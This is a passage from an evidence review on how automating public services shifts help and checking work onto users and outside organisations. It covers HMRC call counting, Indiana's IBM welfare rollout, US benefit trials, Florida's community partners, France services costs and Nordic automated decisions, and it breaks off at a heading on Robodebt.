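In the four months to July 2026, HMRC counted 92.2 percent of calls to its phone lines as handled. Advisers answered 60 percent of all calls, and HMRC lists another 32 percent, or 3.05 million, as "handled by automated systems". In each of the four months, the automated figure equals the number of calls received minus the number of attempts to reach an adviser, so it appears to include everyone who hung up before asking for a person. Some of these callers had heard what they needed in the recorded message, and others will have given up or tried the website without success. Auditors described a similar share of calls in 2023-24, about a third, as deflected.

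HMRC's digital assistant, launched in 2020, is a chatbot that directs people to guidance and can pass them to an adviser on webchat if one is available. People used it 4.5 million times in the first eleven months of 2023-24. HMRC reported that 66 percent of users in 2022-23 did not ask for an adviser. The National Audit Office then tested it with 53 routine tax questions. The assistant could answer simple ones, but users would probably have needed an adviser for about half of the questions, including some about people with several jobs or income from abroad.

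If those questions were typical, half of users needed a person but only a third asked for one. The remaining sixth would have left without an answer, yet they appear as successes in HMRC's figure. Real users may ask easier questions than the auditors did, so the true share could be smaller. But the test is more informative than the 66 percent figure because the auditors checked whether the answers were useful.

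In the French town of Plaisir, AI agents cut missed calls from 55 to 8 percent, according to the French inspectorates' report, published in English as Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues' *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (2026). Here too, the summary does not give the share of callers whose problem the software solved. Suppose that staff still answer 45 of every 100 calls, as they did before, and the software answers another 47. If the software solves half of those, about 32 callers in 100 still go without help. That would be a real improvement on 55, but a much smaller one than the reported drop to 8.

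An agency could find out whether an automated service resolved a person's matter by checking whether they get in touch about it again, through any channel, and by asking a sample of those who do not. In 2024 HMRC could not follow most people from one channel to another, though it was working on this. It plans to introduce an AI-enabled contact centre in phases from 2026-27. If it keeps its current counting method, callers who give up on the new system before asking for an adviser will also be counted as handled.

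## What happens when human help is removed or added: experiments

HMRC could count the callers it cut off, but it did not know how many of them went without an answer. Researchers can more reliably estimate how many people go without a welfare benefit, because the agency records who receives it. If enrolment falls where an agency withdraws help but not elsewhere, some people probably could not get the benefit without that help. Researchers can detect this without records of staff time.

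Staffing records can be badly misleading in such a case. In 2007 the US state of Indiana began moving about 1,500 of its welfare agency's 2,200 employees to call centres run by IBM. A count of the agency's own staff would have fallen by more than two-thirds, although the employees who moved were still working on welfare cases for another employer. Neither employer's payroll would have shown that tens of thousands of people were about to lose benefits.

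### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

In December 2006, Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to handle applications and renewals for three programmes: the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food; Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid, which covers medical costs. The state wanted to reduce fraud and administrative costs and to make applying more convenient.

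Previously, each caseworker in Indiana had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. According to The Nation, applicants under the new system filed online, faxed in their documents and had an interview with a private call-centre worker. Software placed each task in a queue, so people spoke to a different operator every time they rang. The state still made the final decision on eligibility. Indiana automated the flow of work and removed most of the personal help, whereas Sweden's parental benefit system automates many of the decisions.

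The new system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system was performing badly. By then it covered 59 of the state's 92 counties and 48 percent of the caseload. The state ended the contract in December 2009 and chose a "hybrid" system, which returned eligibility decisions to local offices and gave people more chances to meet a caseworker.

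### How the study isolates the effect

The halted rollout left some counties with the new system and others with the old one. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used this difference to estimate the new system's effect on enrolment. They linked monthly records of nearly 3 million recipients to tax data using anonymised identifiers, so they could see when people joined or left each programme and how much they had earned before the rollout.

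Comparing the same counties before and after would have hidden much of the effect, because the Great Recession was pushing more people towards SNAP at the time. In the second- and third-wave counties, the share of residents on SNAP fell by 3 percent or less in the first six months, while it was rising steadily in the counties that kept their caseworkers.

Wu and Meyer used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the comparison counties from the change in the automated ones. Suppose enrolment rose by 20 percent in the comparison counties and by only 2 percent in the automated ones. The automated counties would then have 15 percent fewer recipients than expected, because 1.02 ÷ 1.20 = 0.85. The equation they estimated does this for all counties and months together:

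log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + population controls + error

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects the whole state, such as a recession. "Automated" equals 1 in a county after it switched to IBM's system and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the switch.

The estimate is right only if enrolment in the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel without the new system. Indiana did not choose the counties at random, so this is not guaranteed. It avoided the most populous areas at first, and the automated counties were poorer and more rural than the others. Wu and Meyer left out the two largest counties because those counties were so unlike the rest.

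The evidence for parallel trends is fairly strong. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years before the rollout, through several recessions and expansions of the programme. Unemployment also followed similar paths in both groups before and after the rollout. The SNAP estimates hardly changed when Wu and Meyer added counties just across the state border to the comparison.

Wu and Meyer also looked at programmes that IBM did not run, which should have been unaffected. They found almost no effect on Social Security or Medicare, but enrolment fell by 2 to 3 percent in free or reduced-price school meals and in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled. They suggest that people had stopped hearing about these programmes from their caseworkers. That is plausible, but enrolment among poorer residents of the automated counties may also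 have been following a slightly different trend for some other reason. An error of 2 or 3 percent would matter little for the SNAP and TANF results, but it would be about as large as the estimated effect on Medicaid.

### How many people lost benefits

One year after the switch, enrolment was lower in all three programmes than the comparison counties implied.

| | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
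| How often recipients must renew | Every 6–12 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Effect on enrolment after one year | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Approximate number of people | −37,000 | −9,000 | −15,000 |
| Average effect over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |
| Effect after six years | −3% | None | −2% |

The numbers of people are rough estimates based on the population of the automated counties and the share of residents in each programme just before the rollout. They overlap because many people received more than one benefit.

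The six-year figures describe enrolment four years after Indiana abandoned the system. The lasting fall in Medicaid enrolment is the least certain of Wu and Meyer's results, though they consider it important because it would mean that a short-lived failure kept people out of the programme for years. IBM's system arrived in whole regions at once, and when the researchers allowed for counties in the same region being affected by the same events, the Medicaid estimates were no longer statistically significant. The short-run effects on SNAP and TANF remained significant, but only at the 10 percent level. The 3 percent gap in SNAP enrolment after six years could also be due to chance.

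These estimates come from the July 2023 version of the study. The University of Virginia (2025) lists an October 2024 draft, and the paper appears in American Economic Journal: Economic Policy's *Forthcoming Articles*, so the final figures may differ.

### Who needed the caseworkers

The new system reduced the number of people joining each programme by similar amounts. The large differences between programmes in the table come mostly from people leaving. Over the first three years, the new system raised the share of recipients who left each month by an average of 1.05 percentage points in TANF and 0.74 in SNAP, but by only 0.04 in Medicaid, which is indistinguishable from zero.

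TANF families are poorer than most people on Medicaid, so they might have been less able to cope without help. Wu and Meyer tested this by following people who received all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5 percent, SNAP by 4.2 percent and Medicaid by almost nothing. Because the same people kept one benefit and lost another, the programmes' rules must explain most of the difference. TANF recipients have to renew every six months and report every change in income in between, which gives them many more chances to make a mistake. People on Medicaid may also have found help elsewhere, because hospitals and doctors want their patients to be insured.

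The need for human help therefore depends partly on how often an agency asks for paperwork. A legislature could reduce that need by requiring renewals less often, without hiring advisers or buying software.

Different people were lost at application and at renewal. After the switch, new SNAP recipients in the automated counties had prior incomes 8.9 percent lower than expected from the comparison, and were more often disabled. The people who no longer joined were therefore mainly better-off applicants, who had less to gain from a difficult application. At renewal, by contrast, the people who left SNAP had incomes 7.9 percent lower than expected, were more often disabled, and had received the benefit for longer.

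Wu and Meyer describe this as needier people being "screened out" at renewal, but the comparison is with people who leave SNAP in normal times, many of whom leave because they have started to earn more. If the new system also pushed out recipients with average incomes, the people leaving would look poorer than usual even if they were no poorer than the average recipient. Those who stayed on SNAP had slightly lower earlier incomes than expected, so over the two stages together the programme lost somewhat more of its better-off recipients.

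Some of them may not have been entitled to the benefit. The share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and Wu and Meyer think the system probably did keep out some ineligible people. The 15 percent fall is therefore an imperfect measure of unmet need, because it combines eligible people who could not manage without a caseworker, people who decided the benefit was not worth the trouble, and some who were ineligible.

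### Three failures at once

Indiana changed much more than the amount of personal help. The call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. IBM's system was paperless, so people had to resubmit any documents that the local office held only on paper. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 by early 2009. A single missing document could lead to a refusal, even if the applicant had sent it.

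The system also treated mistakes on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letters that followed did not identify the mistake. Some call-centre workers were so far behind that they recommended denials just to make their processing times look better. These denials would have improved an indicator based on processing times.

One case from Indiana's later lawsuit against IBM involved a woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but the person she reached could not or would not make an exception, and she lost her benefits. More operators working under the same rules would not have been enough to help her.

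The study cannot show how much of the lost enrolment was due to each of these causes. However, SNAP enrolment in the automated counties began to recover around July 2009, when IBM and the state agreed on a plan to correct the problems, and before local offices took the decisions back. This suggests that the way IBM ran the system caused some of the damage, which better-staffed call centres might have prevented.

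Remote service continued after Indiana's failure. Ten states offered online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for SNAP in 2002, and every state offered at least one of them by 2016. Indiana is good evidence that an agency can do serious harm by removing caseworkers before their replacement works, as HMRC also found when it cut staff too early. But Indiana's was one badly run system, introduced at the start of a deep recession, and we can learn little from it about software that decides straightforward cases correctly.

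### A late interview and a closed office

Two other American studies come closer to isolating the effect of access to staff, because the rest of the process stayed the same.

In San Francisco, SNAP recipients must have an interview with a caseworker when they renew. The office assigned interview dates at random within the last month of the certification period, according to the American Economic Association. Recipients who missed their interview had between a few days and several weeks to reschedule, depending on how early it was. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, used these dates to measure the effect of the extra time.

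In the 2020 version of their paper, Homonoff and Somerville found that people with later interviews were over 20 percent less likely to renew. Those who failed to renew because of a late interview date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Most of them soon enrolled again, so the office had to process new applications from people it could have kept enrolled. But a quarter were still without SNAP more than a year later. They were as needy as the average recipient, so the late interviews did not just remove people who hardly needed the benefit.

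Everyone in this study had the same rules and the same caseworkers, but some had more time to try again, and this difference alone had a large effect. An agency that automates its scheduling could give people more time at almost no cost by offering earlier interviews.

Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied a more drastic loss of access in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019). The Social Security Administration closed some of the field offices where staff help people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li compared the areas around these offices with areas whose office closed later, which resemble them more closely than areas that never lost an office do.

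Closures reduced the number of people who received disability benefits in the surrounding areas by 16 percent, while applications fell by 10 percent. Fewer people applied, and those who did were less likely to succeed. The effects were largest for applicants with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions, whose cases may depend most on how well someone presents the evidence.

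Crowding at the neighbouring offices, which could not handle the work shifted to them, seems to have mattered more than longer journeys.

### Adding a person on the telephone

All these studies are about help that people lost, whereas a trial in Pennsylvania offered help to people who had not asked for it.

For *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo worked with Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit that helps people claim benefits. They identified about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who received Medicaid but not SNAP, although they were probably eligible for it. In 2012, 42 percent of eligible older people received SNAP, compared with 83 percent of all eligible people.

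The researchers randomly divided the participants into three equal groups. The first received nothing. The second received a letter from the state saying that they probably qualified and giving the number of its welfare department. Most of this group also got a reminder postcard if they did not call. The third received almost the same letter and postcard, but with the number of Benefits Data Trust. Its staff asked callers about their circumstances, filled in and submitted the application, advised on documents and dealt with later questions from the state.

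| Within nine months | No letter | Letter only | Letter and personal help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number in the letter | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied for SNAP | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled in SNAP | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Callers who applied | – | 31% | 60% |
| Cost per person contacted | – | $1 | $7 |
| Cost per additional enrolment | – | about $20 | about $60 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, differences between the groups should be due to the letters and the help. About the same share of people called in both groups that received letters, so the promise of help did not attract more callers. But callers with someone to help them were about twice as likely to apply as those without.

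The help hardly changed the approval rate for submitted applications, which was about three-quarters in all three groups. Most of the unmet need in this trial was therefore for help finishing and sending an application. This differs from the finding on disability offices, perhaps because a SNAP application depends on bills and income records, while a disability claim involves medical judgement.

Pennsylvania already let people apply online, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo describe its system as one of the better state designs, so a poor website was not an obvious explanation. Many people entitled to the benefit needed more than a good online form.

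The letter alone produced 40 percent of the extra enrolments that the letter and the help produced together, at a seventh of the cost per person. A computer can select people from Medicaid records and print such letters with little human work. Without the reminder postcard, enrolment in the letter-only group was 2 percentage points lower.

Adding personal help cost about $85 for each person who enrolled but would not have done so after a letter alone. The help added $6 per person contacted and raised enrolment by a further 7.1 percentage points. The $60 in the table is lower because it also counts people who would have enrolled after just the letter.

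The trial also makes it possible to estimate the hours of work involved, which few studies of user help do. Benefits Data Trust spent an average of 47 minutes on the telephone with callers who applied and about 30 minutes with those who did not. For every 100 people who received the letter, this comes to about 20 hours:

18.1 × 47 minutes + 12.0 × 30 minutes ≈ 1,210 minutes

Those 20 hours produced about seven more enrolments than the letter alone, or roughly 2.8 hours of telephone help for each additional enrolment. This figure excludes work on documents away from the telephone and the time state employees spent on callers from the letter-only group. Counting the employees' time would reduce the difference in staff time between the two groups.

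Three hours of help is not much for a benefit worth about $1,300 a year to each new recipient, but the help also creates more casework. The group with personal help sent in 62 percent more applications than the group with only a letter, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate the state's administrative cost at about $134 per applicant, well above the cost of the help. An agency with a fixed budget for caseworkers may therefore have reason to limit user help. In this case the state would still benefit, since the federal government pays for the benefits and the state's residents spend them largely in local shops.

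About 90 percent of the increase in enrolment remained after 23 months, so the help did not just speed up applications that people would have made anyway.

The letter and the help did not reach those in greatest need. People who enrolled because of either one had higher incomes and were less often ill than those who enrolled without them. The 70 percent who never called looked needier than those who did. This fits the pattern in Indiana, where making applications harder mainly deterred better-off applicants. The trial therefore probably understates the total need for help, because some people may need a home visit, or someone who speaks their language, before they would respond.

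Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found no significant differences between individual advisers' results. If most advisers do equally well by working through the same questions, software might take over part of the conversation. The trial did not test this, and some callers may have applied only because a person encouraged them to continue.

### Removing the step instead of helping with it

In Indiana, automation gave people more to do by themselves. An agency can instead use information it already holds to do some of that work for them, so that they don't need anyone's help.

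The clearest evidence comes from health insurance in Massachusetts, which Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner studied in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2025). The state used to assign a free plan to people who had qualified for subsidised insurance but had not chosen one. When it stopped, they had only the small task of choosing a plan themselves, but enrolment fell by about a third. The people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

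Automatic enrolment therefore signed up people who might never have called, without the reminders, calls and advisers that this would otherwise have required. This is strong evidence against the idea that automation always increases the need for human help. However, these people had already applied and shown that they were eligible, so automatic enrolment replaced only the last part of the process.

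Agencies can also drop a requirement altogether, which removes the need for both user help and case handling without any new technology. California used to require SNAP recipients to send in a report every quarter. After it ended this requirement, more recipients kept their benefits, and the state no longer had to pay staff to check the reports. Unrath found that frequent reporting had mostly deterred higher earners and less needy recipients, as its defenders would hope. But the checks cost more than the state gained from deterring these people, so ending them was still worthwhile.

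Combining forms can have a similar effect. Cholli and Wu (2026), in *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net*, studied a reform that streamlined the applications for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF. The number of people in several programmes rose more than the number in any single programme. Between 38 and 62 percent of the gains came from people already in one programme who joined others. They had already managed to claim one benefit, so separate paperwork had probably kept many of them from claiming the others.

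*Paperwork Burdens Cost One in Eight Working-Age SNAP Recipients Their Benefits* (Gupta, Waxman and Karpman, 2025) reports a survey of adults under 65 in families that received SNAP in 2024. One in eight had their benefits stopped or interrupted that year because of difficulties with renewal. Because this was not an experiment, we can't tell how many would have kept their benefits with an adviser's help or a simpler form. Some may no longer have been eligible. Gupta and colleagues warn that changes to SNAP in the 2025 federal budget law may cause more interruptions.

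Fully automatic enrolment would be harder in SNAP than in the Massachusetts scheme. A household's benefit depends on its rent, utility bills and medical expenses as well as its income, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo point out that the state cannot establish eligibility from its existing records alone. Pennsylvania's computers could identify people who probably qualified, but somebody still had to ask them what they paid for heating. A simpler benefit formula would remove some of these questions, but it would also match the payment less closely to each household's needs.

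## Help given outside the agency: surveys and fieldwork

Indiana paid IBM for the work of the caseworkers it moved to call centres. Florida had begun a similar change three years earlier, but it asked libraries, hospitals, churches and charities to give much of the personal help, mostly without pay. The state's welfare agency then needed far fewer staff, and its accounts did not include these organisations' hours.

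### Florida's community partners

Until 2004, each family that applied to Florida's Department of Children and Families for food stamps, cash assistance or Medicaid had one caseworker who handled the whole case. Under the new system, ACCESS Florida, people apply online, have a short interview, often by telephone, with whichever worker is free, and ring a call centre if they have questions. Staff still decide who is eligible, so the automation is mainly in the application process.

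*Modernization of the Food Stamp Program in Florida* (Cody, Nogales and Sama Martin, 2008) evaluated the state's changes to the program for the US Department of Agriculture. It drew on interviews with 148 staff of the Florida department and 36 people at partner organisations, and on discussion groups with 111 clients and eligible people who did not receive food stamps. Between 2004 and 2006, the Florida department cut its posts by 36 percent, from 6,447 to 4,109, and closed 62 of its 145 offices. Its annual operating costs fell by 25 percent, or $73 million, after inflation. *ACCESS Improved Productivity; Additional Refinements Would Better Manage Workload* (2008), a report by the Florida legislature's audit office, OPPAGA, found that the state cut 43 percent of the posts and $83 million of funding over a slightly longer period, from 2003-04 to 2007-08.

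Part of the saving came from work that nobody had to do any more. The eligibility interview used to last an hour, but for over 90 percent of applicants it now took at most 15 minutes. The department also stopped asking most people to prove their rent or household size.

Other work moved to the applicants. An internal audit in 2003 had found that caseworkers spent 90 percent of the interview typing in data. Applicants now did the typing themselves, which took discussion group members 20 to 80 minutes. Many of them probably still saved time, because they no longer had to sit through a long interview or make as many as three trips to an office. Most members thought the changes were an improvement, although many missed having their own caseworker. For people who could manage the form, the total human work may well have fallen.

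People who could not manage the application form alone needed help in person. By September 2006, 2,495 organisations had signed up as "community partners". About two-thirds had agreed to the highest level of service, "Gold", which meant providing a computer, telephone and copier as well as staff to help people apply. Several partners told Cody and colleagues that many clients could use the form alone once somebody had shown them how, so some of this need was temporary.

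The department gave some partners its surplus computers, but it paid few of them. Most of those it did pay could receive no more than $60 a day, or about $1,200 a month. In the three areas that gave figures, 3, 7 and 24 percent of partners had such an agreement. If 10 percent of all partners had received the maximum for a full year, the department would have spent about $3.6 million on them:

250 partners × $14,400 = $3.6 million

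That is 5 percent of the $73 million it saved. The true figure was probably lower, since OPPAGA found that most of the state's 20 circuits funded only three to five partners each, out of 3,478 in all. Paying every Gold partner the maximum in 2006 would have cost about $24 million, a third of the saving. These are the closest figures available to a reinvestment share for Florida, although they leave out the department's own call centres and the staff who helped people in its lobbies.

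Medical providers and community partners funded about 200 positions at the department, according to the Pioneer Institute's *Automated Community Connection to Economic Self Sufficiency*, a favourable account of the programme. Hospitals, which want their patients to be insured, had paid for eligibility staff on their premises before 2004, so automation did not create this arrangement.

Many partners had already been helping their own clients to apply, and food banks hoped that more food stamps would mean fewer requests for emergency food. But some organisations refused to join because they thought the department was asking them to do its job, and others feared that their staff would have no time for their usual work. Wu and Meyer describe the partners as having little funding or training. Most of the partner staff whom Cody and colleagues interviewed had received between an hour and half a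 day of training, though some received it months after joining.

Nobody knows how many hours the partners worked, but an example gives a sense of scale. The department received about 104,000 applications in July 2006. If partners helped with a quarter of them, for an hour each, and other months were similar, they would have worked 312,000 hours a year, or about 210 full-time equivalents at 1,500 hours each. That is a lot of unpaid work, but it is only about a tenth of the staff time lost when the department cut 2,338 posts, so it would not explain most of the reduction. The department gave each partner its own web address to count the applications made there, so it could have estimated the hours by timing a sample of them.

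The new division of labour raised the department's productivity figures. Field staff processed an average of 36 applications a month each in August 2007, up from 14 four years earlier. But their job had changed, since the call centre and the partners now did most of the explaining. Field staff also refused a larger share of applications (34 percent, compared with 25 percent before the online form), and some people applied again because nobody had explained the first refusal. Approvals per worker still rose to roughly 2.3 times their earlier level.

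Users had more trouble getting answers. The call centres received about 883,000 calls a month in the second half of 2007 and answered 37 percent of them. More than half got a busy signal. These figures count every call, so a person who redialled ten times is counted ten times. Partners could not provide the missing help, because they did not know the eligibility rules and often had no staff to spare for following up on a case. OPPAGA recommended giving new applicants a single case manager again, with staff taken from the call centres.

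Some people may have gone without help. Growth in the number of food stamp recipients slowed across the state after the reform, and it slowed most in counties where an office had closed. Falling unemployment could explain the statewide slowdown, but it less easily explains the difference between counties. Cody and colleagues did not design their study to isolate the effect of the reform, and the counties that lost offices may have differed in other ways. The shares of elderly, disabled and Hispanic recipients hardly changed, which is some evidence against a large loss of access among the people most likely to need help.

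### Who pays for France services

France built its network of help points with public money, so more is known about what they cost. Advisers at France services centres give basic help with health insurance, family benefits, pensions, farmers' social insurance, job seeking, taxes, the post, and interior and justice ministry procedures. Two housing and environment bodies joined in 2024.

The main evidence is the Cour des comptes' *Programme France Services (2020-2023)* (2024). The auditors visited 18 France Services centres and surveyed all 531 centres in four regions, and more than 60 percent of those surveyed replied. France had 2,840 centres, including branches, at the end of 2023. They handled nearly 9 million requests that year, up from 1.17 million in 2020, and dealt with 82 percent of them on the spot.

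The auditors estimated the total cost at about €350 million for 2024, of which the state budget paid about €113 million. They found that the local bodies running the centres, two-thirds of them local authorities, carried more of the cost than the state and the partner agencies put together. The local share must therefore have been more than €175 million, which leaves a ceiling for what the agencies paid:

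€350 million − €113 million − €175 million = €62 million

The whole programme cost about €39 per request over 9 million requests, and the agencies whose procedures people needed help with contributed less than €7 of that. The cost per request is slightly too high because it divides 2024 spending by 2023 requests. The agencies' share is also less clear-cut, because the post office and the farmers' insurance fund pay for some centres by running them themselves.

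The state and the agencies pay most centres a flat sum, which rose from €30,000 to €35,000 in 2023 and was due to reach €50,000 in 2026. An average centre costs about €123,000 a year. According to a finance report by the Assemblée nationale, the flat sum was a compromise between the state and the agencies, and it leaves local bodies with a large bill. Because the sum is flat, an agency that makes its online form harder to use pays nothing extra when more people go to a centre for help. The Cour des comptes proposed a supplement, paid by the state and the agencies, for centres where each adviser handles more than three requests an hour.

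That threshold also gives a rough estimate of working time. At three requests an hour, each takes 20 minutes, so 9 million take 3 million hours, equivalent to about 2,000 full-time staff working 1,500 hours a year. The cost would then be well over €100 per hour of help. Either requests usually take longer than 20 minutes, or much of the money pays for premises and for keeping small rural centres open when nobody is waiting.

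It is much harder to establish what the agencies saved. The state's local administration lost 11,000 full-time equivalents between 2010 and 2022, or 14 percent of its staff, and 839 local public finance offices closed between 2019 and 2022. The 2,000 is nearly a fifth of the 11,000, but this is not the share of saved time that France reinvested, because many of the cuts had nothing to do with automation and the 11,000 posts exclude the health insurance, family benefit and pension funds, whose users the centres also help. The spending figure is also only an estimate, because the programme has no single budget that includes the estimated costs of local bodies. The auditors asked the ministry to draw one up.

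The agencies also still help people in person themselves. France services provides about 14 percent of face-to-face reception for the services in its basic range. If the two figures count contacts in the same way, the agencies' own counters still received people about 55 million times a year.

### The budgets for 2025 to 2027

Demand for the centres has continued to grow, reaching a million requests a month in 2025, a year earlier than planned, according to a Sénat report on the 2026 budget. The president announced in June 2025 that 200 more would open by 2027, but the Sénat committee considered this unrealistic with the money in the budget bill. At the average cost, 200 centres would need about €25 million a year. The planned flat payment of €50,000 per centre would cover only €10 million of that.

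The state also subsidises "digital advisers", who help people use computers and online services and teach them to do so alone. They have helped more than 2.7 million people in over 4 million sessions, according to an amendment by members of the Assemblée nationale who wanted to restore the scheme's funding. The government's bill for 2026 proposed cutting that funding by €27.8 million, or 66 percent, which implies a budget of about €42 million in 2025 and €14 million in 2026. The government had already proposed less for 2025, when its bill contained only €28 million, according to another text from the Assemblée nationale.

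A member of the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale said the money for 2026 would pay for 1,000 funding agreements, compared with 4,200 in 2024. Each agreement would provide about €14,000, which is too little to pay a full-time adviser, so the host organisation has to find the rest or end the job. The Sénat called the scheme structurally important but now "en péril" (in danger).

This cut would reduce the state's recorded spending on user help, but it could increase the work of France services. The Cour des comptes found that the centres' advisers are good at helping people complete a procedure, but cannot make them more independent online without support from others who teach digital skills. A person who never learns to use the tax website will come back for help with next year's return.

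### Counting people who need help

Records from help points cover only the people who came. At France services, 58 percent of users are over 55 and only 6 percent are under 26. More than 90 percent of users are satisfied. Young people may need less help, ask a parent instead, or not know about the centres, which most users discover by word of mouth. Only a survey of the whole population could distinguish these explanations.

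Population surveys have produced very different numbers, partly because they measure different things. In France, the share of people who gave up on a procedure was about 12 percent in the 2017 survey and 32 percent for 2021. The earlier figure covers common administrative procedures in general and the later one only those online, where a person who abandons a web page may then settle the matter at a counter, so the two cannot be compared directly. HMRC's estimate that a fifth of its customers could need help online is a measure of possible need, and many people who could need help never ask for it.

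In France, 67 percent of adults completed at least one online procedure in 2021, according to a figure cited by the Cour des comptes. The remaining third includes people who had nothing to apply for, people who went to a counter, and people who got somebody else to do it. The survey may count a daughter who files her father's tax return as a competent user and her father as a non-user with no problem.

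The Cour des comptes also cites a 2022 opinion survey by the Institut Paul Delouvrier on what people want from public services. Better follow-up of their case came first, at 44 percent, ahead of more available staff (43 percent) and being directed efficiently with personal support (38 percent). An agency could meet some of the demand for follow-up with a web page that shows the progress of a case, but the other two mostly require staff.

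None of these figures shows who gave the help or how long it took. Researchers can ask about both in a survey, but the answers are likely to be rough. Few people remember months later whether a neighbour spent 20 minutes or an hour on a form, and relatives who help with everything may not think of one form as a separate task. Asking people on the day they finish or abandon an application would give better answers.

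### Users who have to find the errors

Users may also take over the checking of decisions, and this work is even harder to see than help with forms. When software makes a decision, the first person to read the result is often the person it concerns, whereas a caseworker would at least have looked at the file.

Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar, and Terhi Esko, a sociologist, studied how Finland prepared its general legislation on automated decisions. The Tax Administration and Kela, the social insurance institution, were already making such decisions, but the authorities that oversee legality had found that these lacked a legal basis. Koulu and Esko read all the statements that organisations and others submitted on the draft. According to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*, they found that the statements dealt mainly with what authorities needed and hardly at all with citizens'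 views.

Yet the system relies on citizens as what Koulu and Esko call quality controllers. The person affected by a wrong decision is usually the one who has to complain, and the authority also relies on these complaints to learn that its software has a fault. This works only if people can recognise a wrong decision. Koulu and Esko doubt that they always can, because people tend to trust computers and may not understand how the software reached its result. They also warn against assuming that the difficulty will disappear as younger generations grow up. A 20-year-old may be quick with a phone and still not know how a benefit office works or what to say to it.

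The study analyzed statements about a law. It did not survey users or measure how many errors people miss, so its conclusion about quality control is an argument about risk. The Swedish audit offers some support for this argument, since many agencies there had learned of wrong automated decisions from the public or caseworkers.

Sweden makes about 3 million decisions on parental benefit a year. If parents spent five minutes checking each one, that would take 250,000 hours, the equivalent of about 170 full-time staff. They might have checked a caseworker's decisions just as carefully, in which case automation would not have added to their work. Users are also poor substitutes for an agency's own checks in one respect, because they have much less reason to report an overpayment than an underpayment.

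### Where the freed time goes

An account of automation should include both the work shifted outside the agency and what agency staff do with the hours they gain. Two Swedish municipalities made opposite choices about how to use those hours.

Nordesjö, Ulmestig and Scaramuzzino (2024), in *Saving time for activation or relationships?*, studied social assistance offices in two municipalities, under the pseudonyms Västerby and Sydstad. Social assistance is the means-tested payment for people with no other income. Each municipality has fewer than 50,000 inhabitants. In 2021 the researchers interviewed 17 people, some of them in groups, including managers, specialists, caseworkers and job coaches. Both municipalities used rule-based software. In Västerby it suggested a decision on each application, while in Sydstad it mostly copied the online application into the caseworkers' system.

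Västerby used the freed time to handle more applications. Its caseworkers now concentrate on money and rarely meet applicants. New applicants once waited weeks to see a job coach and are now supposed to see one within a day. The municipality now employs fewer caseworkers and more job coaches, so some of the freed time went to another kind of personal help. The job coaches spoke of having "luxury time" with clients because they no longer had to discuss the clients' finances. The caseworkers send routine questions to the municipality's general customer service, so part of the help they gave users is now counted in another unit's hours.

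Sydstad wanted its caseworkers to spend more time with clients, and set a target of 30 percent of working hours for meetings and other contact. The caseworkers did gain time, but they gave the software little credit. "In itself, the robot has not made any difference," one of them said. The office had saved them time by no longer routinely asking for every document, a change it could have made without any software. Florida's savings also came partly from this kind of change.

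More time with clients did not necessarily mean better help. Caseworkers in Sydstad had to meet everyone once a month, including people who needed only an occasional email, and some could not see the purpose. Sydstad would score well on a measure such as the user-help share because of those meetings, whether or not they helped anyone.

Interviews are well suited to finding this out. A time sheet would show that contact hours had risen in Sydstad, but not that the caseworkers thought some of the meetings were pointless or that they credited the paperwork rule for the time they had gained. Interviews with seventeen people in two small municipalities cannot show how common either model is, but they show that the same aim of saving time can lead to quite different kinds of work.

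Interviews are much weaker as a source of hours and costs. One caseworker in Västerby put the load at 150 to 170 households each, compared with perhaps 30 in another municipality. A fair comparison would have to add the hours of Västerby's job coaches and customer service, because caseworkers elsewhere may also do the supporting and motivating that Västerby has given to its coaches. Without those hours, the difference in caseload does not show that automation made caseworkers five times as productive. Sydstad's 30 percent was a target, and the interviews do not establish how much time caseworkers actually spent. Managers who introduced a system also have reason to describe it as a success. Nordesjö and colleagues did not interview clients, so the study contains no evidence about how long people spent on the online application or who helped them with it.

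Case files can answer some questions that interviews cannot. Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, examined 800 social assistance cases from four medium-sized Swedish municipalities, half from before the software was introduced and half from after. They concluded that it relieved social workers of only part of their administration and that individual assessments still needed a person. Decisions were also much less generous afterwards, especially on requests for anything beyond the standard national allowance, which depend most on individual judgement. The researchers found no significant link between the software and whether applicants were granted assistance, so something else may have made the offices stricter. Neither the case files nor the caseworkers' hours would include any help that applicants then got from relatives or charities after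 the municipality refused them.

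## The cost of correcting automated errors: inquiries and case reports

An agency that refuses an application or demands money back can close the case at once. If the decision was wrong, the correction may come years after the agency has reported its savings. Failures in Australia and the Netherlands were so large that inquiries and parliaments asked what correcting them had cost.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

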